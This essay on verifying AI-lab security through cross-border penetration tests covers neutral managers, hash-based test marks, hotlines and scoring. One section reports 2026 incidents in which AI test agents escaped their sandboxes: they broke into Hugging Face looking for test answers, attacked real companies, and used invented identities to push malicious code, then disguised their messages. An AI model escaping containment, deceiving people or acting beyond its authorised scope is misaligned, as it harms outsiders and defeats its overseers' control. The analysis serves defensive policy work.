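In August 2018 a security company told the Democratic National Committee, which runs the US Democratic Party nationally, that somebody seemed to be trying to trick users of the party's voter database into giving up their passwords. The midterm elections were less than three months away, and Russian hackers had broken into the committee before the 2016 election. On August 22 the committee's security chief, Bob Lord, told the state parties that it had contacted the FBI. The committee also locked voter-file accounts across the country, which disrupted some canvassing and phone banking, Vice reported.

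The next day the committee admitted that the hackers were testers working on behalf of Michigan Democrats, according to MPR News' *DNC says attempted cyberattack wasn't Russia. It was a test from Michigan* (2018). Barrow's *Hacking attempt into Democrat voter files was actually a phishing test* (2018) quotes Lord as saying, "This was an unauthorized test, not an attack." The committee's mistake was a natural one, because the testers had copied several features of real attacks on the voter file (The Register, 2018).

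The alarm lasted about a day and disrupted some of the party's campaign work. It ended quickly because the testers were on the same side and admitted what they had done. If Michigan Democrats had invited Russian testers instead, the FBI would have correctly traced the apparent attack to Russia, and Moscow's explanation that somebody in Michigan had agreed to it would have sounded absurd.

A government that is told of a test in advance also needs to tell the staff who would detect it. In January 1995, Russian radar crews took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile, and aides brought President Boris Yeltsin the briefcase for ordering a nuclear strike. Norway had notified Russia of the launch weeks earlier, but nobody had told the radar crews.

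The two governments can't tell every defender about a covert test, but they can set different rules for responses inside and outside the lab. Inside, defenders should treat every intruder as a real attacker by locking accounts, disconnecting machines and collecting evidence. An official must ask the neutral manager whether the intruder belongs to a test before anyone publicly accuses a foreign government, hacks back or expels a diplomat. By then the defenders have already removed the intruder, so the answer doesn't help them catch it.

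If officials asked this question only during tests, the defenders would soon learn that a question meant a test. Officials should therefore ask it about every serious intrusion, year-round, and the manager should answer the official, not the lab. If the manager takes an hour to answer, a real attacker gains an hour in which nobody outside the lab acts against it. That delay seems a minor drawback, since governments seldom respond to spying within an hour anyway.

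### Marking a test without giving it away

The manager needs some way to recognize the red team. Commercial testers often declare the internet addresses from which they will attack. A rival state's red team could give the manager its addresses and a sealed list of its tools. If the defenders caught a program, the manager could compare its fingerprint with the list.

A lab can cheat by using any mark that identifies the red team to friendly parties. In the earlier example, catching the red team raised the probability that a lab was strong from 30% to 49%, because strong labs caught it more than twice as often as open ones. But suppose every lab's defenders get the address list and catch the red team 95% of the time. Then 285 of the 300 strong labs and 665 of the 700 open ones catch it. The probability stays at 30%, so the verifying state learns nothing about a lab's strength from seeing it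 catch the red team.

Declared addresses also make the red team less realistic, even if the list stays secret. A real thief can keep switching to new servers, whereas a defender who finds one of the red team's five permitted servers may be able to find and block the other four.

The sealed list of tools has a different flaw. Red teams adapt their tools as they go, which changes the fingerprints, and AI agents write new tools during the attack, so an honest red team would leave behind many programs that are not on the list. Some of the listed tools would also be ones that any criminal can download, so finding one wouldn't prove that the red team had put it there.

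A better mark would be one that only the manager can read. It could work like this:

- Before the test, the red team and the manager agree on a long secret number.
- Each time the red team puts a program on a machine, it combines the secret number with the machine's name and the date, calculates the fingerprint of the result, and stores that fingerprint in the program.
- Defenders who find the program see a string of random-looking characters, which plenty of ordinary software contains.
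- The manager, who knows the secret number, repeats the calculation. If the results match, the program belongs to the test.

An outsider who doesn't know the secret number can't produce a valid mark, and if they copy a marked program to another machine, the mark will name the wrong machine. A valid mark therefore shows that a program belongs to the test. Some red team actions, such as logging in with a borrowed account, leave no program to mark, so the manager has to rely on the red team's log for those. The red team also decides which programs to mark, so an unmarked program may still be part of the test.

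### A third party that attacks under cover of the test

A thief who learns of a test has a good reason to attack while it is running, because the attack may pass for part of the test. Suppose the defenders notice ten intrusions in 20 weeks, nine of them by the red team. If the control team assumes that all ten are part of the test, it will let a real attack continue.

The thief may even use the red team's own access. In October 2019, British and American agencies reported that Turla, a Russian hacking group, had taken over Iranian hackers' tools and servers and used them to get into other organizations. To the victims, this would have looked like an Iranian operation, just as a theft through the red team's access would look to the defenders like part of the test.

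A third state that wanted to wreck a testing agreement between two rivals could break into a lab during a test, cause some damage and leave traces of the verifying state's methods. People who already distrusted the agreement would readily believe that the verifying state was responsible. Russian military hackers left false clues of this kind, pointing to North Korea, when they disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics.

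Joint monitoring is the main safeguard. Every day, the manager compares the red team's log with the lab's records. Anything in the lab's records that is missing from the log is either a real intrusion or a breach of the rules, and the manager tells the control team at once. AI can make this comparison quick. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026, the company used AI to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), this took hours instead of the usual days.

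The company first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the log was full of attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers. A neutral manager should have such a model ready before the test begins, and both governments would need to trust it.

The comparison covers only what the lab's systems recorded, so the manager will miss an intruder who leaves no trace in them. A top-tier attacker is the most likely to do this.

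### Maps, leftovers and the spy who was invited

The verifying state could follow every rule and still gain valuable intelligence. To reach the dummy, the red team has to learn how the lab's network is laid out, who has access to what, and which defenses work. That knowledge would also help in a later theft, or in the sort of sabotage that some strategists want states to be able to threaten.

The agreement can limit what leaves the lab. It could require the red team to work only through computers that the neutral manager runs in the tested state. These computers would record everything that passes through them and block outgoing files. The testers would go home without their notes, but they would remember a good deal, and their government would surely ask them about it.

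AI agents have an unusual advantage as testers because the manager can erase their notes and records after the test, and the model will retain nothing they learned unless somebody trains it on those records. For this to work, the agents must run on computers that the verifying state can't reach. That state would then have to place its own model's weights on a rival's territory, which is roughly the danger the agreement exists to prevent. It could avoid this by using an open-weight model, but the attack would be weaker.

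A backdoor is worse than a map of the lab's network, since the verifying state could use it to get back in years later. The lab can look for every tool on the red team's list and rebuild the machines the team is known to have entered. But a state that wanted to leave a backdoor would keep it off the list and put it on some other machine. The agreement can at most deter this. It could provide that any foreign tool discovered later that isn't in the log counts as a hostile intrusion and not as a testing error.

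Keys and code left behind in a system are dangerous even when nobody means to leave them. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, one group of AI agents at OpenAI regained control of an internal system on July 19, 2026, by using key material and code that earlier agents had left there.

### The testers as a target

A third state that wants a lab's weights may find it easier to break into the red team than into the lab. The red team has borrowed accounts, working tools and an up-to-date list of holes in the lab's security, and a contractor with twenty employees is unlikely to guard them as well as a frontier lab guards its weights.

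*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) examines a similar risk. It was written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank, with support from Google, and draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. It covers the private firms and researchers who evaluate AI models, but not government evaluators. Those firms also receive access that outsiders would like to steal.

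Two of the risks that Hurel and colleagues describe make all the others worse. One is credential compromise, in which somebody steals an evaluator's passwords or keys. The other is access persistence, in which an evaluator's access stays active after the work has ended and an adversary exploits it. The researchers rate both as high for anyone with access to the computers that train or run the models. A penetration test aims at exactly this sort of access, which they describe as the "hardest to detect and revoke." They call the ratings indicative, however, and public evidence on some of the risks is thin.

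In August 2025, hackers stole the digital keys of a chatbot that many companies had connected to their customer databases, and used the keys to take large amounts of data. In April 2026, an unauthorized group reportedly used access that Anthropic had given a contractor to reach Claude Mythos Preview on the day of its limited release, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*.

Hurel and colleagues recommend measures including access that expires automatically, physical security keys, the narrowest permissions that the work allows, and a check of the evaluator's security before it receives anything. They make the model's developer responsible for the technical measures. This suits rivals because a lab can make the accounts it lends expire without having to trust the foreign testers.

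Automatic expiry doesn't affect accounts that the red team has stolen or created, and a good red team will have many of them. Checking the testers' security is also awkward, because the tested state would get to inspect a rival's computers and tools. The neutral manager could do the checking instead and require the red team to work from a single guarded site, but that site would be an extremely attractive target during the test.

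### Damage to a training run

An accident during a test could look like sabotage. In an interview with Defense One (2017), Buchanan recalled a claim by the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden that Syria lost its internet connection in 2012 because somebody made a mistake while trying to spy on it. The outage happened during a civil war and could easily have been mistaken for the start of an attack.

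AI agents can do damage through sheer persistence. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that on July 4, 2026, constant activity by test agents knocked out a service that OpenAI's research systems used to install software. The later response to the wider incident delayed training of OpenAI's frontier models.

Investigating the damage may cost a lab more than the damage itself. Suppose a lab trains a model on 100,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each, or $200,000 an hour. A crash that destroys four hours of work costs $800,000. If the lab then stops training for three days to find out whether the foreign testers caused the crash, it loses another $14.4 million.

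The lab will have to ask that question often, because large training runs crash frequently. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, unexpected failures interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If failures come at random at that rate, there is a 28% chance that one will follow within an hour of any given action by the red team. Over a 20-week test, some failures will almost certainly follow the red team's actions closely enough to look suspicious.

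The two governments could let the red team enter the training machines only between runs or just after the lab has saved a copy of the model. This limits how much training could be lost, but the defenders would know when to watch, and a real thief wouldn't keep to that schedule. It may be better to put the training machines off limits and place a copy of the dummy on similar machines that are doing less important work, though the test would then miss any weakness found only on the training machines.

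An attacker who altered the training data could spoil a model without anyone noticing for months, whereas a crash would be visible. A lab can compare hashes of its data from before and after a test, but engineers also change the data for legitimate reasons, so someone would have to explain every difference.

### AI agents that leave the test

In the summer of 2026, three organizations disclosed that AI agents in their hacking tests had acted against real outsiders. None of the organizations had intended this.

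OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, on machines with no direct internet access. The agents found a way out on July 8 and broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13, looking for the answers to their test. On July 16 Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, said it didn't know which model was responsible, and reported the attack to law enforcement.

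OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a worried customer asking whether its data was safe. On July 19 an alarm about something else went off in OpenAI's systems. On July 20 its staff found Hugging Face passwords among files that the agents had stored, and Hugging Face said it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI (2026) made this public on July 21. The day before, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still described the breach as one of the first documented cyberattacks driven by an AI agent and did not mention a test.

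Suppose the agents had belonged to a Chinese red team with permission to test one American lab, but not Hugging Face. If Washington had asked on July 17, Beijing would have denied in good faith that it was involved, and would have had to retract the denial three days later. Few people in Washington would have believed either statement.

Declared addresses would not have helped, because the agents sent some of their traffic through strangers' accounts on other services. The earlier warnings didn't help either. A monitoring tool had raised an alarm on June 27, but the staff on duty decided they didn't need to stop the test.

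The second case began with a misunderstanding, which Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes. Irregular ran hacking challenges for Anthropic in which models had to break into fictional companies. The models were told in the prompt that they had no internet access, but the machines were connected. One fictional company shared its name with a real website, and in four runs Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company instead. It reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another challenge, Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped after identifying it as real.

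Anthropic found these incidents by searching 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure. It managed to reach two of the three affected organizations, and neither had noticed anything. In a later review, Anthropic counted four incidents instead of three.

The two companies were partners with every reason to be frank with each other, and they still misunderstood whether a network was connected to the internet. Rival governments could easily misunderstand where a lab's network ends. The verifying state might then spend months breaking into unrelated companies while believing, and telling everyone, that its test was under control. If one of those companies found the intruders, its government would have good evidence of a foreign hacking campaign and nothing to indicate that the intrusion was part of a test.

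The third case is the July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had given its agents internet access so that they could download tools. In the most serious of the runs that went wrong, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real, publicly used software project, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one of the maintainers to approve the code. When somebody objected in public, the agent edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

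An outside investigator would probably have taken this for the work of an intelligence service. It resembles the XZ Utils attack of 2024, in which someone spent more than two years winning a volunteer programmer's trust before hiding a backdoor in a widely used program. Many experts suspect a state was responsible. If AISI had been testing a Chinese lab with Beijing's permission, China would have found British government computers using false identities and an anonymity network to corrupt software relied on around the world, none of which the permission would have covered.

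| Tester | When the intrusion or other outside activity began | When the tester recognized it | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 11 at Hugging Face | July 20 | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic and Irregular | April | July 24 | Nobody, until Anthropic searched its records |
| AISI | July 25 | July 28 | AISI's own security staff |

AISI did best because its general security monitoring detected the unusual traffic. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the activity had already gone on for three days.

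A test on a lab's live network is harder to contain than any of these, because the lab has to stay connected to its staff, customers and suppliers. The most direct safeguard is to let the agents connect only to machines on an approved list. This can fail, as it did in OpenAI's case, where the agents got out through a flaw in the service that was supposed to limit their access.

Human approval would add a second barrier, but people can't check everything. Spending 30 seconds on each of the 17,000 events in Hugging Face's log would take one person about 142 hours, and the agents did most of their work in a weekend. A more practical rule would require approval only when an agent is about to enter a machine it hasn't used before. The rules should also state plainly what the agents may not do. Nobody had instructed AISI's agent not to deceive people, because earlier models hadn't seemed to need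 that instruction.

### Calling a real intrusion a test

A government caught spying on a lab might claim it was only carrying out the agreed test. A secret, random start date makes that claim more plausible, since an intrusion in any month could be the test.

The neutral manager can refute a false claim that an intrusion was part of the test. The manager knows the dates, holds the red team's secret number and receives its log, so an intrusion outside the agreed period, with no valid mark and no log entry, is not part of the test. The agreement should bar governments from adding anything to the test afterward. A spy could still work alongside the red team during the agreed weeks and, if caught, claim that someone forgot to log a few actions. Treating unlogged intrusions as hostile removes most of the benefit of that excuse, though it will occasionally mean punishing an honest mistake.

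The tested state could lie as well. If its lab was about to fail the test, it could stage damage, blame the red team and call off the test, claiming it was an act of aggression. A complete log would be the red team's best defense. If the team is innocent, the log will show no connection to the damaged machines, though a determined accuser will say it is incomplete.

The events of July 2026 also gave any state caught hacking a foreign company a plausible new excuse, that its AI agents escaped from a test. OpenAI's account was credible because its records matched the victim's, down to individual passwords. Governments could agree that anyone who claims an accident must hand over comparable records within a few days, though a state with real secrets in those records might refuse even if it was telling the truth.

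### What a hotline could do

On September 25, 2026, after President Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The Chinese government confirmed this the next day, as ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reported. The American text uses "SI," for superintelligence, President Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text uses "AI." Neither announcement specifies who will staff the channel, what counts as an incident or how soon the other side must reply.

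*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the proposal before the summit was for a system through which the two countries would notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. In mid-November the two governments were still developing the system, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*. It would cover serious incidents involving either country's models, and the governments also planned to share good practices for testing advanced models.

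Escaped test agents fit that description well. If a Chinese red team's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Beijing could have used the channel to say so as soon as it knew, name the machines involved and explain how to shut the agents out. A question such as "Is this intruder yours?" might also fit, if the two sides agree that an intrusion into a lab is an AI incident. Advance notice of a test probably doesn't fit, because a planned test isn't an incident. The dialogue would be a better place to negotiate advance notice.

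Since 1988 an agreement has required Washington and Moscow to announce launches of their long-range missiles at least 24 hours ahead, with the planned date, launch area and impact area. Such notice would ruin a covert test, but each government could instead send the other a sealed message every week, whether or not it planned a test, and reveal the contents later. Neither could then invent a test afterward to excuse an intrusion. The message would be a cryptographic hash computed from a short text, such as "no test this week," and a long random number. Without the random number, the other side could hash "no test this week" itself and see whether the result matched.

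A government that uses the hotline to ask about an intruder also reveals that it has found one. If the other government was spying, its hackers can then cover their tracks before the defenders have finished watching them. Officials might therefore delay the call until they have learned all they can, and by then the alarm could have spread.

Earlier hotlines have a mixed record. The United States and Russia set one up for cyber incidents in 2013, and in October 2016 the Obama administration used it to warn Moscow against interfering in the American election. Russia received the message but continued to deny interfering. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from the US defense secretary, according to the Pentagon.

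*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before they face such a crisis. The open rehearsal would be a good occasion to start that habit. The two sides could stage a false alarm on the replica network, place the call and measure how long it takes to reach someone who knows about the test and has the authority to stop it.

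## Acting on the result, and other ways to arrange the test

Before the first test, while neither knows which side will do worse, the two governments should agree on the consequences of each result. These consequences also affect how the test is designed, because a state that expects a heavy penalty for losing will try to negotiate a test it can't lose.

### Breach or defect

The governments could treat a captured flag as a breach of the agreement, which might free the other side from its own promises. Or they could treat it as a defect that the lab must fix by a deadline.

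The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) takes the second approach. When a plant's guards lose a mock assault, the NRC records a "performance deficiency" and grades its seriousness. At the lowest grade, the NRC takes no further action once the plant has corrected the problem. More serious findings can lead to extra inspections and ultimately to an order to shut the plant down.

This approach suits AI labs too, since a strong red team would probably get into all of them today. If every captured flag counted as a breach of the agreement, both states would soon be in breach and the agreement would collapse. A breach is better defined as something a government can control, such as missing a repair deadline without good reason, tipping off the defenders, lying to the neutral manager or refusing a retest.

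Some invented figures show how much this choice matters. Suppose a lab has a 50% chance of losing a test with a broad scope and a 15% chance of losing a narrow one. If each loss costs the tested state $1 billion in penalties, narrowing the test saves it $350 million on average. Now suppose the state pays the $1 billion only if the lab loses and then doesn't make repairs, and that the repairs cost $100 million. The lab will make them, so narrowing the test saves only $35 million on average. The state still has a strong reason to repair the lab but much less reason to weaken the test.

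A state could neglect security and let the red team find its holes without risking a penalty. The agreement could discourage this by treating a second capture through the same kind of hole as a violation of its terms.

### How a test shrinks

Embarrassment alone can turn the tested side against a test. According to Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, the NRC had staged mock attacks at 57 of the 68 operating American nuclear plants by 1998, and 27 had failed to stop the attackers even though the owners had strengthened security beforehand. Lyman says that instead of fixing the problems, the industry pushed the NRC to end the program, which it did that summer.

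Staff members leaked their objections to the press, and the NRC had to bring the tests back. The industry then proposed that plants run their own exercises while the regulator watched. The NRC was about to agree when the attacks of September 11, 2001, made weaker security politically unpopular. The commissioners approved much the same idea in April 2026. Lyman has campaigned against the idea for years, but the sequence of events is still a warning to anyone drafting a testing agreement.

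In Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, justified the change by saying that plants know their own sites better and will make the exercises more realistic. The NRC will still choose the target inside the plant. It will also drop labels such as "effective" and "ineffective," which Groom thinks encourage a win-or-lose mentality. The revised security inspections as a whole will need about half the resources, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026).

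Dropping the labels may help guards learn, and the NRC's inspectors, who are at the plants all year, can judge security in other ways. A verifying state has few other ways to judge a rival's lab, so it needs the score, but it can agree not to punish the rival for a bad one.

A test is also of little use if nobody acts on the result. The Pentagon inspector general's *Followup Audit on Corrective Actions Taken by DoD Components* (2020) checked whether the US military had dealt with problems identified in an earlier audit of its red teams. It found that the military did not consistently fix the weaknesses its red teams reported, or even list them for repair. MeriTalk reported that this was partly because nobody had assessed how the weaknesses affected the military's missions, and because repairs did not get priority for resources. As of June 2026, a federal website still listed four of the inspector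 general's recommendations as open. A lab will probably be even slower to act on a rival's findings than the military was to act on those of its own red teams.

### Repairs and retests

The lab should get the full report at once, and if the hole is in a commercial product, its maker has to know too. Any public announcement should probably wait until the lab has fixed the hole, since it could show thieves where to look. The NRC, for example, gives Congress a classified report on its mock attacks along with the public one.

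Europe's bank rules are a useful model for the contents of the repair plan but not for its timing. For each shortcoming, the European Commission requires the plan to give the root cause, a proposed repair with an expected completion date, the staff responsible and the risks of not fixing it. But the reports and the replay can take ten weeks, and the bank has eight more weeks to deliver the plan after the authority accepts the reports. At the rate the UK AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026, the length of the hacking tasks that AI can complete would grow by about 80% in those 18 weeks.

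A lab should therefore put temporary protection in place within days, as nuclear plants do while they work on a permanent repair. It could keep the weights on fewer machines, for example, or have somebody approve every large transfer. For the specimen test, the two governments might agree on terms like these:

| Score | What follows |
|---|---|
| A: dummy not reached, every intrusion noticed | A dated statement, and the next test on the normal schedule |
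| B: dummy not reached, an intrusion missed | Better detection within three months, then a retest of detection |
| C: dummy reached but not captured | A repair plan within 30 days and a retest within six months |
| D: dummy captured from a foothold | The same as C, plus temporary protection within three days |
| E: dummy captured from outside | The same as D, but with the retest within three months |
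| Void | A repeat within three months, paid for by the side that spoiled the test |

In a retest, the red team should first try the old route again, which AI agents could do cheaply. This shows whether the lab has fixed that vulnerability, but a lab that expects the same attack may have fixed nothing else. A different team should then attack by any permitted route, starting on a random date. The lab in the specimen test lost partly because nobody opened an alert, so its retest should check both whether somebody has adjusted the software and whether people now read alerts.

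### What to say after a failed attack

A government whose lab has kept out a rival's hackers will want to call the lab secure. The verifying state shouldn't certify that it is, because a failed attack may raise the probability that the lab is strong by only a few percentage points, and the red team may have withheld its best tools. The lab could also use a certificate to argue for less testing.

The European bank rules avoid the problem by having the authority certify only that the test took place. Its attestation gives the dates, the functions tested and left untested, the number of days of active attack, whether the bank used its own staff as testers and which documents the authority examined. It doesn't say whether the bank is secure. A statement about an AI lab could be equally plain:

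> From March 1 to July 18, twenty attackers with AI agents and $5 million tried to copy a stand-in file at this lab. They did not reach the file, even after receiving a researcher's account in week 11. The defenders noticed four of six intrusions. Nobody tested the buildings, suppliers or cloud host. This statement expires after six months, or sooner if a much stronger AI model appears.

This would be a B in the specimen test. Politicians may find the wording disappointing, but neither side would have to withdraw it if someone broke into the lab soon afterwards.

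### Settling disputes

Suppose the red team captures the dummy by using a supplier's account, although suppliers were off limits. The tested state will want to throw the result out, but a thief wouldn't have respected that limit either, so the lab should still close the hole. The manager can leave the capture out of the score and still require the repair. The verifying state should also face a penalty for breaking the rules, such as paying for the investigation and losing its right to choose the next red team. Otherwise, red teams would break the rules whenever they got stuck.

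The red team may say it succeeded but refuse to say how, perhaps to protect a zero-day. The manager could confirm from the copied file that the team has the dummy, but not that it used a permitted method, since a bribed employee could have supplied the file. The lab also couldn't fix the vulnerability without knowing what it was. The red team could show the method to the manager in confidence, and the manager could tell the lab only which of its defenses failed. If the red team refuses even that, the capture should lead to a second test but not to penalties.

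Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list increasingly forceful ways to deal with ambiguous findings about a state's use of AI chips. Most of them would also work for a disputed test:

1. **Clarification.** The manager preserves the logs and puts written questions to both sides, who have a week to answer.
2. **A standing commission.** Experts from both states meet within a month. Baker and colleagues quote a 1985 study of arms control that wanted such a commission to be "entirely on the side of preserving agreements."
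3. **A focused investigation.** The red team repeats only the disputed step, on copies of the machines, while both sides watch.
4. **A partial penalty.** If the dispute is still open after three months, the manager records the result as unresolved, and the lab's next test comes early.

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a commission of this kind in 1972. It handled many technical questions, but it could not settle a dispute in the 1980s over a large Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk. Moscow did not admit until 1989 that the radar was a violation. Governments can use such a commission to clear up misunderstandings, but it can't force them to admit cheating.

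The NRC already has a category for unresolved results, "indeterminate", which it uses when something has badly skewed the outcome of an exercise, for example if the guards won by methods that weren't in their plant's plan or that contradicted their training. But if an unresolved result carries no penalty, a state can start a dispute whenever its lab is losing. Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties to stop a state from hiding a serious violation behind several ambiguous ones. The two governments could, for instance, count two unresolved results in a row at the same lab as one captured dummy.

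Baker and colleagues also mention switching off some or all of a state's AI data centers during an investigation. That might make sense if the state seemed to be secretly training a dangerous model, but it would be an extremely expensive way to settle a dispute about a test.

### Five other arrangements

**Testers from a neutral country** would have less reason to hide a vulnerability for their own government to use. Baker and colleagues expect states to trust a third party's good faith more readily, but they warn that third parties may take longer to set up and lack the intelligence capabilities of major powers. They suggest a compromise in which a national verification office hires citizens of third countries to conduct interviews. The office could also hire them as testers. It would be hard to find a country that has first-rate hackers and that both Washington and Beijing consider neutral.

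**Having the tested state's own red team run the test while foreigners observe** would require little new law because the foreigners would not attack anything. Harack and colleagues expect verifying states to prefer checking directly and tested states to prefer an intermediary that can protect their secrets. They point to the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that combats money laundering, whose members evaluate one another by sending experts.

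Before 2001, the mock attackers in tests of American nuclear plants often included a plant's own guards, which made the tests inconsistent, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections*. The NRC later required a clear separation between attackers and guards to avoid conflicts of interest. Lyman reports that the leader of the NRC's old testing program dismissed the industry's first proposal for self-run exercises as a "rubber-stamping of whatever the industry decided it could afford." Foreign observers could choose the target and the date, but they would struggle to tell whether the attackers were really trying.

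**A joint team** would have members from both states. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 as an example of rivals developing verification methods together. Each side would see how hard the other was working, so there would be fewer disputes. But neither would use a secret tool in front of the other, so the team would be weaker than either state alone, and the test would be closer to purple teaming than to a real attack.

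**An attack on a replica** of the lab's network can't disrupt the lab or expose its customers' data. The tested state might make the replica more secure than the original, so the manager should compare the settings of randomly chosen machines in the two networks. If 5% of the replica's machines had been made more secure, a sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. The replica could run in a neutral data center like those Harack and colleagues propose for other verification work. Both states would monitor the data center, and either might be allowed to wipe it in an emergency.

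**An open reward** would go to anyone who captured the flag. Harack and colleagues favor such prizes for finding flaws in verification equipment. They suggest paying only for new flaws, so that people report them quickly, and raising the prize as the design improves. Offering a reward for attacking a working lab would be reckless, because the lab would be giving anyone permission to attack it, and its defenders couldn't tell contestants from thieves. Offering one for attacking a replica would be much safer.

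| Arrangement | What the verifying state learns | What may leak | Law needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifying state's own team | The most, if the team really tries | Maps and holes, to a rival | Permission and protection for foreign attackers |
| Neutral testers | Somewhat less, but more credible to both sides | Maps and holes, to a third country | Nearly the same |
| Tested state's team with observers | Little about the hardest attacks | Only what the observers see | Very little |
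| Joint team | What both sides are willing to show | Some tools and some of the lab's layout | Permission for visitors, and export licenses |
| Replica | Flaws in the design, but little about the staff | The network's layout | The lab's consent and perhaps export licenses |
| Open reward on a replica | Roughly what a break-in costs ordinary hackers | The layout, to everyone | Legal protection for all contestants |

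### Attacking a device instead of a lab

States may also want to test the equipment that would verify other AI agreements. Baker and colleagues describe devices that record the data passing between AI chips or measure the chips' power use to check what a data center is doing. They recommend developing and piloting such devices, then having world-class red teams attack them before they are manufactured at scale. The attackers could come from intelligence agencies or an international competition run by NIST.

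Lucid Computing, a startup, is already trying this on a small scale. Its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes equipment that the company is adding to two servers with eight Nvidia H100 chips each, at a government-funded research institute. The equipment should show where the chips are, how the institute is using them and which model is loaded, without revealing the model's weights or data. It has to estimate computing work from power use to within 10%, and detect when somebody moves the chips without permission or network traffic exceeds agreed limits.

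Lucid builds the equipment and repairs any flaws. The institute's red team writes the test plan, which Lucid doesn't see in advance. The red team's attacks include trying to fake the power readings and tamper with the hardware. The two agree on publication rules before testing starts, and negative results will be published along with positive ones. Lucid proposed the claims that the red team will attack, so the red team isn't completely independent. But the separation is still stronger than what the nuclear industry now has.

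Lucid says that sixteen chips are not a frontier cluster, that nobody has worked out how to scale up to a hundred thousand, and that the result will not be good enough for a treaty. The project is also unusual. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes other work in the field, including Amodo's own pilot, but Lucid notes that Amodo has rated adversarial testing among the field's least developed parts.

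A device is much easier to test than a lab. Each state can take copies home, attack them for as long as it likes and destroy a few, without a foreign team entering anyone's network. The test disturbs no customers, and nobody would mistake it for an act of war. The claim being tested is also narrower, such as "this meter is accurate to within 10%", which a red team can refute in an afternoon.

The builders can also publish much of a device's design, whereas no lab would publish a map of its network. One researcher told Baker and colleagues that about 90% of the red teaming at the researcher's own laboratory was on open-source hardware, because it is much easier to study. Harack and colleagues argue that public scrutiny could find flaws that even the great powers would miss. Baker and colleagues would still keep some details secret, so that a cheating state couldn't be sure of fooling the device.

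However, a single flaw could affect every copy of a device in the world, and a state that found one might keep it secret so that it could cheat by fooling the device or spy by stealing data through it. But each state would have to worry that the other had found the same flaw, which gives both some reason to report it.

Labs still need penetration tests even if their verification devices have been tested, because a perfect power meter can't show whether a thief could copy the weights. Harack and colleagues also warn that verification equipment creates new routes for attack. Once a lab has installed the equipment, its next penetration test should include it.

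### What states would accept

Past treaties give some idea of which arrangement two rivals would choose. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari used an Uppsala University database to study 99 ways of checking compliance in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. Treaties between two states relied on the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time and on inspectors from an international institution 4.9% of the time. Treaties among many states used inspectors from an international institution 47.4% of the time. Under the INF Treaty, for example, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and checked the trucks that left it.

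Under a bilateral agreement, the United States and China would therefore probably send their own testers instead of asking a neutral country. The figures are only a rough guide, since these inspectors mostly looked at things the host had agreed to show them, and none had to break in. For an agreement among many countries, Andersson Sundén and colleagues instead recommend a new international inspectorate, partly because states would find it harder to dismiss its findings as political.

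The same figures count against relying on a neutral manager, who keeps the secrets and decides the scores in most of the procedures described so far. Two great powers have seldom given an outsider that much authority. They might accept a pair of managers, one from each side, who had to agree on every decision. Digital fingerprints and sealed reports would still work, but a test plan that must be kept from the defenders would be less safe, because one of the managers would come from the defenders' own government.

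After an open rehearsal, a realistic next step would be for each state's contractors to attack a replica of one of the other's labs while officials from both sides watched. Each state could also take the other's proposed verification devices home and attack them there. A covert attack on a working lab would give much better evidence, but two governments that had never done anything like this would be unlikely to start with one.
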